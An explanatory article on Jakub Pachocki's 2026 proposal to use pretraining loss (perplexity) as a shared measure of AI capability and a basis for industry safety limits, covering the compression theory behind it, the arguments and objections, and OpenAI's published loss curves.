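# Perplexity as a Measure of AI Capability: Jakub Pachocki's Argument

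## What perplexity measures and what Pachocki claimed for it

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. The higher the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, the lower its perplexity. Researchers have used the measure since the 1970s, mostly among themselves. The AI search company Perplexity is named after the term but is otherwise unrelated to it.

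On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented perplexity to a wider public in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that progress in training better predictors is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". He wants AI developers to use perplexity as a common measure for comparing their models and setting shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's scores for models ranging from GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, to one the company has not released. He admitted that the scores would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

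Pachocki is a Polish computer scientist with a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on its Dota 2-playing system, GPT-4 and its reasoning models. In May 2024, according to PrometheusRoot's *Jakub Pachocki*, he succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. His view of perplexity has a history at OpenAI. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, already described the first stage of training as compression and preferred perplexity to task-based tests as its core measure.

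In November, Pachocki proposed a new use for perplexity, as a measure of the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, had called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, points out that this left open how to measure the pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

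### Tokens, training and held-out text

Language models process and predict text in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but in computer code it may be a bracket or a variable name. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of data through the model, and at each token an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

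Everything after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. This kind of reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (intermediate steps, also made of tokens) before giving a final answer. This lets them work through problems they could not answer directly.

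Pachocki uses perplexity as a measure of the base model. OpenAI computes it on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. Otherwise a model could score well through memorization, since one that had seen a file many times could give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1 and still predict badly elsewhere. Cornelißen reports that the test text comes from OpenAI's internal source code, and copies of private code are unlikely to appear on the public web. The test set is also a fixed snapshot, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a detailed Chinese summary of the essay, so old and new models are tested on the same text.

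### From probabilities to a score

The calculation starts from the loss, the quantity that pretraining pushes down. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is its exponential:

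perplexity = exp(L)

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the procedure using the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate", does the same for every other token, and averages the results.

For example, suppose a model has read `for i in`, the start of a common line of Python, and the next four tokens are `range`, `(`, `n` and `)`. The probabilities here are invented.

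| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `(` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `n` | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| `)` | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The right-hand column adds up to 3.32. Dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of 0.83, and exp(0.83) is a perplexity of about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had faced 2.3 equally likely options.

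About 70 percent of the total comes from the single token `n`, because the logarithmic loss rises steeply at low probabilities. Easy tokens already add little to the loss, so improving on them reduces it only slightly. If a better model gave `n` a probability of 0.20, the loss would fall to 0.66 and the perplexity to 1.93. If it instead became certain of the opening bracket alone, the loss would fall only to 0.80. Once a model predicts the routine parts of a text well, further gains have to come from the tokens that are hard to predict. In code these are often names and values, and a model can predict them better if it has identified which variable, thirty lines earlier, holds the length of the list.

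The idea of counting options came from speech recognition. In 1977 Frederick Jelinek and three other researchers at IBM wanted to measure how difficult a recognition task was, which was usually done by vocabulary size. They objected that a thousand words make for a much easier task if some of the words almost always follow certain others, and perplexity takes this into account. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) tells this history and also converts some of OpenAI's figures to perplexity, which helps because Pachocki published the loss, under the name log-perplexity. His 0.99 cannot be a perplexity, because the lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gave every actual token a probability of exactly 1.

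| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | effective reasoning by chain of thought |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | solving one long-standing mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 | 1.97 | lower end of a range (0.68 to 0.70) where he expects new abilities that nobody can yet name |

The future range extends on both sides of a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Nothing suggests that abilities should change at that particular point.

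A drop from 2.69 options to 2.14 looks small for the distance between the first ChatGPT and a system that settles open problems in mathematics, partly because an average over code hides where the uncertainty is. If, for example, three tokens in every four were completely predictable, the whole loss would fall on the fourth. An average loss of 0.99 would then be equivalent to about 52 options on each hard token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 21. Small differences also compound over a long text. Across a file of 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.23 per token means that the better model gives the whole file a probability e^230 times higher, which is roughly a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The size of the change in the reported figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the predictions have improved, though none of this shows that a lower loss makes a model more intelligent.

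### The argument in six steps

Pachocki's case runs from a fact about prediction to a proposal for the industry.

1. Training a predictor is training a compressor. Pachocki calls the two equivalent and cites Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a result on how briefly one can store a message. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, makes the link explicit: pretraining loss, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of bits per token that an ideal code built on the model's predictions would need. GPT-3.5's 0.99 comes to about 1.43 bits per token, and 0.76 to about 1.10.

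2. Good prediction requires general ability. On this view intelligence consists in compressing the regularities of the world, and prediction is how one tests the compression. A very large body of data contains proofs, programs, arguments and reports of experiments, so a model that is to predict all of it well needs some grip on all of those subjects.

3. Later methods mostly harness what pretraining made. From a distance, Pachocki writes, AI seems to be built like older software, out of many techniques aimed at particular abilities. He grants that the techniques exist, but in his account they mostly put to use the intelligence that comes from a single, simpler and less interpretable process.

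4. Past falls in loss came with new abilities. The connections in the table above are his evidence, together with a change in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics once the loss had dropped below 0.8. 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, relays his recollection of colleagues watching on Slack, the company's chat system, as a model solved one after another of the problems they had thought about for years. Nobody had trained it for those particular problems.

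5. Nobody can tell in advance which ability will come at which loss. Pachocki expects something new between 0.68 and 0.70 and does not claim to know what. By 杨's account, he thinks that people do not yet have tests for the abilities that may appear there.

6. Developers should therefore track the loss, publish it and use it in shared limits. Pachocki wants common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", with progress beyond them conditional on how well researchers understand the behaviour of AI systems. He does not propose where the first limit should sit, as Stanciuc notes.

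These claims have different kinds of support. The equivalence of prediction and compression is a mathematical result that nobody in the debate disputes. The claim that good prediction requires general ability depends on what large bodies of text contain and what models learn from them in training, and no theorem proves it. OpenAI paired loss with ability in hindsight, after it had trained its models and seen what they could do. Post-training, computing power and the surrounding software also changed between models, so the pairings alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from lower loss.

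The word "mostly" in the claim about harnessing matters because it leaves room for post-training to create new abilities. If post-training only draws out abilities that the base model already has, the base model's loss measures all of them, and a developer who publishes it has disclosed the most important thing about the system. But the loss doesn't measure any abilities that reinforcement learning creates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI developments, argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score is worth having but is "missing at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining.

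A limit set at a loss of 0.70 does not limit any particular danger if nobody can say which abilities arrive at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, that no one had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's axis. Pachocki treats this unpredictability as a reason to use the axis rather than discard it, and on this point he has a fair case. Tests for dangerous abilities can find only the abilities somebody thought to test for, while measuring the loss requires no such list. If large falls in loss have repeatedly brought surprises, another large fall is a reason to look hard before going on, even for someone who cannot say what the surprise will be. How strong a reason depends on how regular the past pattern was, and a handful of models from one company is not much evidence to judge it by.

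Pachocki's urgency comes from his forecast that AI systems could bring a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, because they have begun to contribute to the design of training methods. OpenAI has already seen its models' loss fall markedly faster in 2026. He reportedly attributes most of that to long-running research and computing power, and only a small part to automation by AI. The faster fall is therefore not yet evidence of the feedback he worries about, but it does mean that the figure he wants the industry to watch was already falling quickly before any such feedback began.

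### The "alien mind" and the drawing out of its abilities

Pachocki's claim about harnessing rests on a distinction between two activities that people outside the field tend to lump together as "training". The first is creating what he calls "an alien mind", which in 杨's summary refers to the base model before anyone has steered it in a particular direction. The second is eliciting that mind's abilities, by which he means using prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out what is already there.

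The phrase comes from an essay of 6 September 2026. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that in it Pachocki described modern AI as "grown more than designed" and as something OpenAI does not fully understand. "Grown" refers to pretraining, in which engineers write a simple rule for adjusting the model and repeat it an enormous number of times. This produces a complex system that nobody specified part by part. Engineers can examine it afterwards, somewhat as a neuroscientist examines a brain, but cannot fully explain it. "Alien" is also a warning about values. *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, paraphrases him as saying that machine intelligence comes from a process wholly unlike human evolution, and that people should not assume it keeps to human morality by nature.

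In September the phrase covered advanced AI as a whole. By November Pachocki was applying it specifically to the base model. This makes the argument tidier, since the part of the system he considers least understood is now also the only part that perplexity measures. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls a night in mid-2023 when a research project called "RLSlow" produced its first convincing results and persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes the achievement as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. "Unlocking" implies that the capability was already present, which fits his November claim about harnessing.

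Others divide the work similarly but claim less for pretraining. Raschka holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that gives a model tools and tasks) lets it apply what it has. He writes about knowledge where Pachocki writes about intelligence, and the two differ, since a person may know every theorem in a textbook and still be unable to prove a new one. Pachocki himself was more modest in an earlier interview with *Nature*, which The Decoder reported. He said that pretraining gives a model a "world model", an internal map of reality without conscious structure or a timeline, and that a second phase of learning follows.

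If the distinction holds, AI can advance in two separate ways. Better elicitation raises a model's test results without changing the loss of its base model. Better pretraining lowers the loss and may add abilities that nobody has drawn out yet, so that test results lag behind what the model could be brought to do. This lag matters for safety because a developer could have a base model with a dangerous ability, run every test it has, find nothing, and then see the ability appear months later after a change in post-training. Pachocki's argument implies that the loss would at least have shown earlier that the base model was outside the range of familiar models.

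The September essay had already argued that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary but could not manage the problem alone, so developers needed to commit to formal safety bars, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to replace computing power as the bottleneck of progress, according to the editors' note introducing a Chinese translation in 华侨网's *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智* (2026). The September essay did not specify the unit for such a bar, and the November essay proposes the loss, among other measurements.

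Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in the unit, according to 杨: developers test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare; perplexity has no direct link to real tasks; chains of thought can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its perplexity; and nobody knows the entropy floor, the lowest loss any predictor could reach on a given text, so near that floor, a tiny fall in the score might accompany a large gain in intelligence. He also considers the missing link to tasks a merit. In 苏's account, he values perplexity because it reflects how much a model has learned from its data, regardless of whether the model can complete a particular task.

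## Why better prediction should bring general ability

A short calculation confirms the first step of Pachocki's argument, that a predictor is also a compressor. The case for his second step, that good prediction requires general ability, depends on what it takes to predict the harder parts of a text.

### How a predictor compresses a file

Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits, in a form from which a program can restore the original exactly. It gives short codes to what is likely and long codes to what is unlikely, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. In 1948 Shannon proved how far this can go. If a source produces each message x with probability p(x), no code can use fewer bits per message on average than

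H = E[−log₂ p(x)]

where E stands for the average over the source's messages. This quantity is the entropy of the source. An ideal code reaches it by spending −log₂ p(x) bits on each message. A token with a probability of 1/2 therefore costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. Every doubling of the probability of the token that actually comes next saves one bit, as He (2026), in *tufazip*, points out.

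Many tokens cost only a fraction of a bit under this rule, and nobody can store a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, gets around this by turning the whole file into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually came next, divides that share according to the model's next set of probabilities, and so on. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, `range(n)` comes out like this:

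| Actual token | Probability | Interval that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.50 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `(` | 0.90 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 |
| `n` | 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.315 | 0.045 |
| `)` | 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.306 | 0.036 |

The final width is the product of the four probabilities. The encoder needs only enough binary digits to specify a number inside the last interval. Every number that begins 0.010010 in binary lies between 0.28125 and 0.296875, so the six bits 010010 are enough. The same text takes 64 bits as plain characters.

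A second computer decodes the number by running the same model. The number lies between 0 and 0.5, so the computer outputs `range`, runs the model to get the next probabilities, and continues until it has all four tokens. The ideal length was −log₂ 0.036, or about 4.8 bits, which is the summed loss of the four tokens converted to base 2. Rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole file, however long it is. Training that lowers a model's loss on a text therefore shortens the compressed text by the same proportion.

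Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor by giving high probability to the continuations that add few bits to the compressed file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to complete half-finished photographs. The results were incoherent and noisier than a language model's.

### The entropy floor and the excess

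Shannon's limit assumes that the code uses the source's true probabilities. A language model has only estimates, and its loss has a part for each of these. Write q for the true probabilities and p for the model's. Then

E[−ln p] = E[−ln q] + E[ln(q/p)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, or entropy floor, which no predictor can get below. The second term, the excess loss, is the divergence between source and model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

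In a weather log, nine entries in ten read "dry" and the rest read "wet", in random order. However intelligent a model is, its average loss on this log can't go below a floor of 0.325. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, which is 0.368 above the floor. If it learns to give "dry" a probability of 0.8, this excess falls to 0.037, and at 0.9 it falls to zero. At 0.99 the excess rises to 0.144, because the overconfident model has a large loss on the wet days.

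Nobody knows q for real text, so the excess in a model's loss can't be calculated. But two models tested on the same text have the same floor, so any difference between their losses is a difference in excess. The fall from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 is therefore a real improvement in prediction. If the floor of OpenAI's test text were 0.3, the fall would have removed a third of the excess, and if it were 0.6, about three fifths.

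### Text models that compress pictures

A compressor built for one kind of data usually does badly on others. Delétang and colleagues tested whether this was true of Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes.

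Chinchilla compressed the text to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip. It compressed the photographs to 43.4 percent and the speech to 16.4 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to 48.0 and 21.0 percent according to the detailed results. Either way, it compressed the photographs more than PNG, an image format (58.5 percent), and the speech more than FLAC, an audio format (30.3 percent). Random data, which has no structure to find, became slightly larger.

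The team also trained much smaller models on Wikipedia alone, and these compressed Wikipedia well but failed on other data. One of them, with 3.2 million parameters, reduced the text to 17 percent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the pictures and the speech. Compressing one kind of data well is therefore not a sign of general ability. Chinchilla is larger than the small model and was trained on a broader range of text, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more. It does show that a large text predictor can pick up the regularities of an unfamiliar kind of data from the first part of a short sample, without changing its parameters.

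In July 2026 Greene repeated the exercise on text, using Qwen3, a family of models with public parameters. Two of his three texts appeared about a year after the models, so the models could not have memorized them. The third was James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel full of invented words. He measured the results in bits per byte, where uncompressed text takes 8.

| Compressor | News from 2026 | Papal encyclical of May 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
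|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Each larger model predicts all three texts better, but the choice of text affects the result more than the choice of model. The largest model needs over three times as many bits for Joyce as for the Pope.

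### Counting the program

These figures don't include the size of the program, including the model's parameters. A fair count has to add it, because otherwise a program could contain the whole file, print it on request, and appear to have compressed it to nothing. With the parameters included, Greene's smallest model needs about 4,800 bits per byte on the news articles, hundreds of times the size of the original. He estimates that it would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text before it beat zstd. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 times as much space as the gigabyte it was compressing.

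The idea of counting the program goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal predictor. It runs every possible prediction program at once and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so that short programs count for much more than long ones. The bits that this mixture S needs for a sequence x obey

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

for any prediction program q. In other words, the mixture never does worse than the best program by more than that program's own length, however long the data. If the best program is a million bits long, the handicap spread over a trillion tokens is a millionth of a bit per token. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. But it gives a precise sense to the claim that a single method of prediction can learn any regularity that a program can express.

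Others turned this theory into a test. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) dates the use of text compression as a test of intelligence to Matt Mahoney in 1999. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who had built a mathematical theory of intelligent agents on Solomonoff's work, began offering a prize for compressing Wikipedia. Prediction is only one part of Hutter's theory, in which an agent uses its predictions to choose actions that serve its goals.

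Mahoney's own benchmark uses a billion bytes of Wikipedia and counts the decoder's size as part of the result. In September 2026, an entry by He, of the research company Tufa Labs, took second place by reducing the file to 105.39 million bytes. His program starts from a pretrained model of only 4.33 million bytes, which grows and keeps learning as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the result doesn't have to include the finished parameters. He calls compression of a single file "a limited measure of intelligence", and the failure of the small Wikipedia models on pictures supports this view.

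Pachocki's score measures loss on held-out text and ignores the program's length. Holding out the text prevents a model from scoring well by storing it, but a developer can still lower the loss by making the model larger. This suits Pachocki's purpose, since he wants to know how capable a model is, whatever its size. However, because the score ignores length, the theorems about short programs do not carry over to it directly.

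### From spelling to proofs

The argument that better compression leads to general ability is about the order in which a model can reduce its loss. The easiest patterns to learn are those that help almost everywhere in the text. A model that knows how often each word occurs, how words are spelled and which words tend to follow each other has already removed a large part of the loss. The loss it can still remove comes from tokens that take more than grammar to predict.

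Source code, which Pachocki uses for his test, provides clear examples. Suppose a file defines a function called `total`, and a later line checks it with `assert total([3, 5, 9]) ==`. A model that has learned Python's grammar will predict a value next. One that has learned how programmers write such checks will predict a small whole number. To give 17 a high probability, the model has to infer from the definition that the function adds up the items, and then add them up. Predicting the next line of a proof or a character's reply in a novel requires similar inference.

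Michaud, Liu and colleagues turn this picture into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, which it learns in order of how often each is useful. If these frequencies fall off as a power law, the loss falls along the smooth curves that developers observe. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly traces those curves to the data, which contain ever rarer features beyond the common ones.

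Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for the link between prediction and understanding in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It was recorded the day after GPT-4's release and transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective says "The murderer is", and the next word is a name. A reader has to have followed the clues to predict that name well. Sutskever described text as "a projection of the world" and argued that a network that compresses text very well ends up representing whatever produced it.

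Some evidence supports the idea that better prediction brings general ability. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found inside it a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. Nobody had told the network about opinions, but a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the reviewer's words. Sutskever also noted that models trained on text alone place red closer to orange than to blue. *Scaling Hypothesis* recounts that GPT-3 did arithmetic, translated from English and unscrambled anagrams after training only on next-word prediction.

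These examples show that prediction can produce abilities nobody specifically trained for, but not that it must. A model could also lower its loss on a detective novel by guessing that the murderer is the least suspicious guest, since detective novelists often choose that character.

### Why a small fall in the average can matter

The detective novel also raises a problem, because following the plot can make very little difference to a model's average loss. Suppose there are five suspects. A model that has not followed the plot gives the murderer's name a probability of 0.2, and a model that has followed it gives the name a probability of 0.9. The second model's loss on that token is lower by about 1.5. Across a novel of 130,000 tokens, that lowers the average loss per token by about 0.00001.

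Most tests contain more than one such token, so take a text in which 1 percent of the tokens require real reasoning. If the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, the average falls by

0.01 × (3 − 1) = 0.02

That is a quarter of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale. But on the tokens that require reasoning, the model has gone from the equivalent of 20 equally likely options to fewer than 3. If a solution depends on ten such tokens in a row, the probability of getting all ten right rises from about one in ten trillion to one in 22,000. A developer who can check answers automatically could find the solution by running the improved model many thousands of times, but could not realistically find it with the original. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* similarly argues that on hard problems, the last few tokens a model gets wrong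 can decide whether the answer is right.

Training can find these rare improvements because a token affects the model more when the model predicted it badly. At each token, training pushes up the model's score for the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is therefore 95 times as strong for a token given a probability of 0.05 as for one given 0.99.

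The same arithmetic makes the average hard to interpret. If the loss on each of the other 99 percent of tokens fell by 0.02 and the model's reasoning did not improve, the published score would fall by almost the same amount. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that such averaging "obscures signal", which would help explain why the loss alone is a poor predictor of results on particular tasks.

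### Facts and habits

Much of what lowers the loss has little to do with reasoning. A model that has memorized more function names, dates and addresses will predict better wherever they occur. So will one that has learned a company's habits, such as how its engineers name variables or break long lines. Testing on held-out text does not prevent this, because the same facts and habits appear there too.

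Facts are part of ability, since a programmer who knows the names of a library's functions works better than one who does not. The difficulty for Pachocki's argument is in the later stages, where he expects the most important gains. If what remains to be learned consists of ever rarer features, as the theories above suppose, many of those features may be rare facts, and a model could lower its loss for years by learning details such as the middle names of minor officials. Whether the remaining excess loss comes mostly from such facts or from reasoning depends on the data, and can't be inferred from the equivalence of prediction and compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models which compress better also tend to do better on benchmarks, which counts against the strongest version of this worry, that further gains in prediction would bring only trivia.

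### Whether an imitator can surpass its authors

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a model that learns to predict human writing need not be limited to the ability of the people who wrote it. Someone can multiply two large primes in seconds, but if the text gives the product before the primes, a predictor has to factor it. A scientist can run an experiment and report the result, while a predictor of the paper has to work out the result without running the experiment. A person can make up whatever nonsense words occur to them, but predicting the next one requires a detailed understanding of that person's mind.

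The example of the primes also shows that some excess loss can't be removed in practice. The product determines the factors, so they add nothing to the entropy floor, but no practical predictor can find them when the numbers are large enough. Some of the excess loss in real text may likewise be too hard for any practical amount of intelligence to remove, even though intelligence would help in principle.

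Several readers accepted the conclusion but objected to the argument. Yudkowsky had written that the model's task is harder than being a human. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* answered that human brains also predict, from what the senses supply, and that this task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky agreed that the comparison doesn't hold in general, and said he had only meant to answer the claim that human text imposes a ceiling. He is right on that narrower claim, because a better predictor still gets a lower loss after it has passed the level of the people who wrote the text. This doesn't establish how far actual training goes beyond that level, and another commenter asked why anyone should expect real models, with limited size and data, ever to come close to such feats.

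Sutskever gave a different reply when Patel raised the objection in *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that a model that understands how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour could be asked what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists, and would answer by extrapolating from ordinary people. This reply is more speculative, because the loss on existing text does not measure extrapolation to people who never wrote anything.

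Predicting a text is also different from producing one. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token when the preceding text was written correctly by someone else. When the model writes by itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes. One commenter, relaying an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described ChatGPT wrongly stating in the middle of a chess analysis that a queen had been captured, and then analysing the wrong position. Delétang and colleagues likewise note that good compression does not strongly guarantee good generated text. Reasoning models can now catch many of their own errors, so this limit is not fixed. But they learned much of that skill through reinforcement learning, and the base model's loss does not measure what that training adds.

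### Learning quickly

A comment on *The Slogan Strikes Again* raises a problem for equating prediction with intelligence. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and language models are now far better than the best humans at this kind of game. Yet the commenter considers humans much more generally intelligent. If loss measured intelligence in every kind of mind, the models should have ranked above humans all along. Pachocki can reply that he only compares language models with each other, but then his score only ranks similar systems and doesn't measure intelligence in general.

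The score ignores how much data a learner needed. Sutskever estimated that a person hears one or two billion words in a lifetime. A large model trains on trillions of tokens. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this issue central. In He's summary, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two models had the same loss on the same code, but one had needed a tenth as much training data as the other, that model may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, yet both would get the same score from Pachocki's measure.

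What Greene calls online compression adds up the loss in a way that comes closer to what Chollet has in mind. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and train them in step as the data arrives. The length of the compressed file is then the sum of the losses throughout training, plus the length of a small program. A model that learns quickly produces a shorter file than one that reaches the same final loss slowly. But this measures speed of learning only on the data in the file. Chinchilla's results on photographs go a little further, since it had to adapt within a few hundred bytes to a kind of data largely absent from its training. OpenAI's held-out code is new to the model in its details, but it is the kind of text the model has practiced on most.

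## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI scored thirteen models on this code, from GPT-3.5 to one it has not released, and Pachocki published the results as a chart of loss against time. All the scores are for base models, so the point for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, shows its loss before reinforcement learning.

The scores come from what OpenAI calls its current main evaluation dataset, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have scores only on older datasets. A model's loss can differ greatly from one text to another, as Greene's results for the encyclical and *Finnegans Wake* show, so the curve can't simply be extended back to those earlier models.

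### The published values

Pachocki gave approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in his text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives values for four more OpenAI models. It is a Japanese summary of the reply that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December. For the later models, the table gives their relative positions on OpenAI's chart, as described by Mowshowitz.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
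|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | late 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | far below GPT-5.2's | – |
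| Internal model | unreleased | below GPT-6.2 Astra's | – |

Pachocki connects breakthroughs in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76. No model in the table from before 2026 comes near that loss, so it lies on the last part of the curve.

### Almost flat, then steep

The loss fell by about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out a little over two years apart. That is a tenth of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and because 0.91 is rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.012. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or a closely related one. If so, some neighbouring points on the chart show the same pretraining result under different product names, and the thirteen models provide fewer than thirteen independent measurements.

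GPT-4.5 is the exception in this period, with a lower loss that Mowshowitz attributes to its size. Two months later, OpenAI released o3 on a base model that was worse at predicting code, so the loss went back up.

Mowshowitz dates the next real improvement to GPT-5.3, in early 2026, and calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra "a huge leap". If GPT-5.5 was still only about level with GPT-4.5, most of that leap came in the few months after GPT-5.5.

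Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year along the first line and by about 0.156 a year along the second, which is 7.1 times as steep.

The geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the actual next tokens in a text rises by about 2 percent in a year at the slower rate and about 17 percent at the faster one. Lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the slower rate and about eleven months at the faster one.

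The ratio of seven depends on where the first line begins. That line starts at GPT-3.5, so it averages the large early fall to GPT-4 with a long period of little change. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by about 0.004 a year, and the 2026 rate is closer to forty times that. The acceleration is much smaller when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 models about a year before GPT-4, which gives a fall of about 0.08 a year. But ChatGPT, which made GPT-3.5 famous, came out less than four months before GPT-4, and using that date gives a rate higher than that of 2026.

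The fit also has four adjustable quantities (a starting height, two slopes and the date of the breakpoint) and only about a dozen points to determine them. It is clear from the points alone that the loss fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before, but the figure of 7.1 and the February breakpoint are much less certain.

Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of the fit. Whatever their reason, including it would tend to make the recent slope look too steep. The chart places released models at their release dates, which come after post-training and safety testing, but an unreleased model can only be placed at its evaluation date. It therefore appears earlier than it would if OpenAI had waited to release it.

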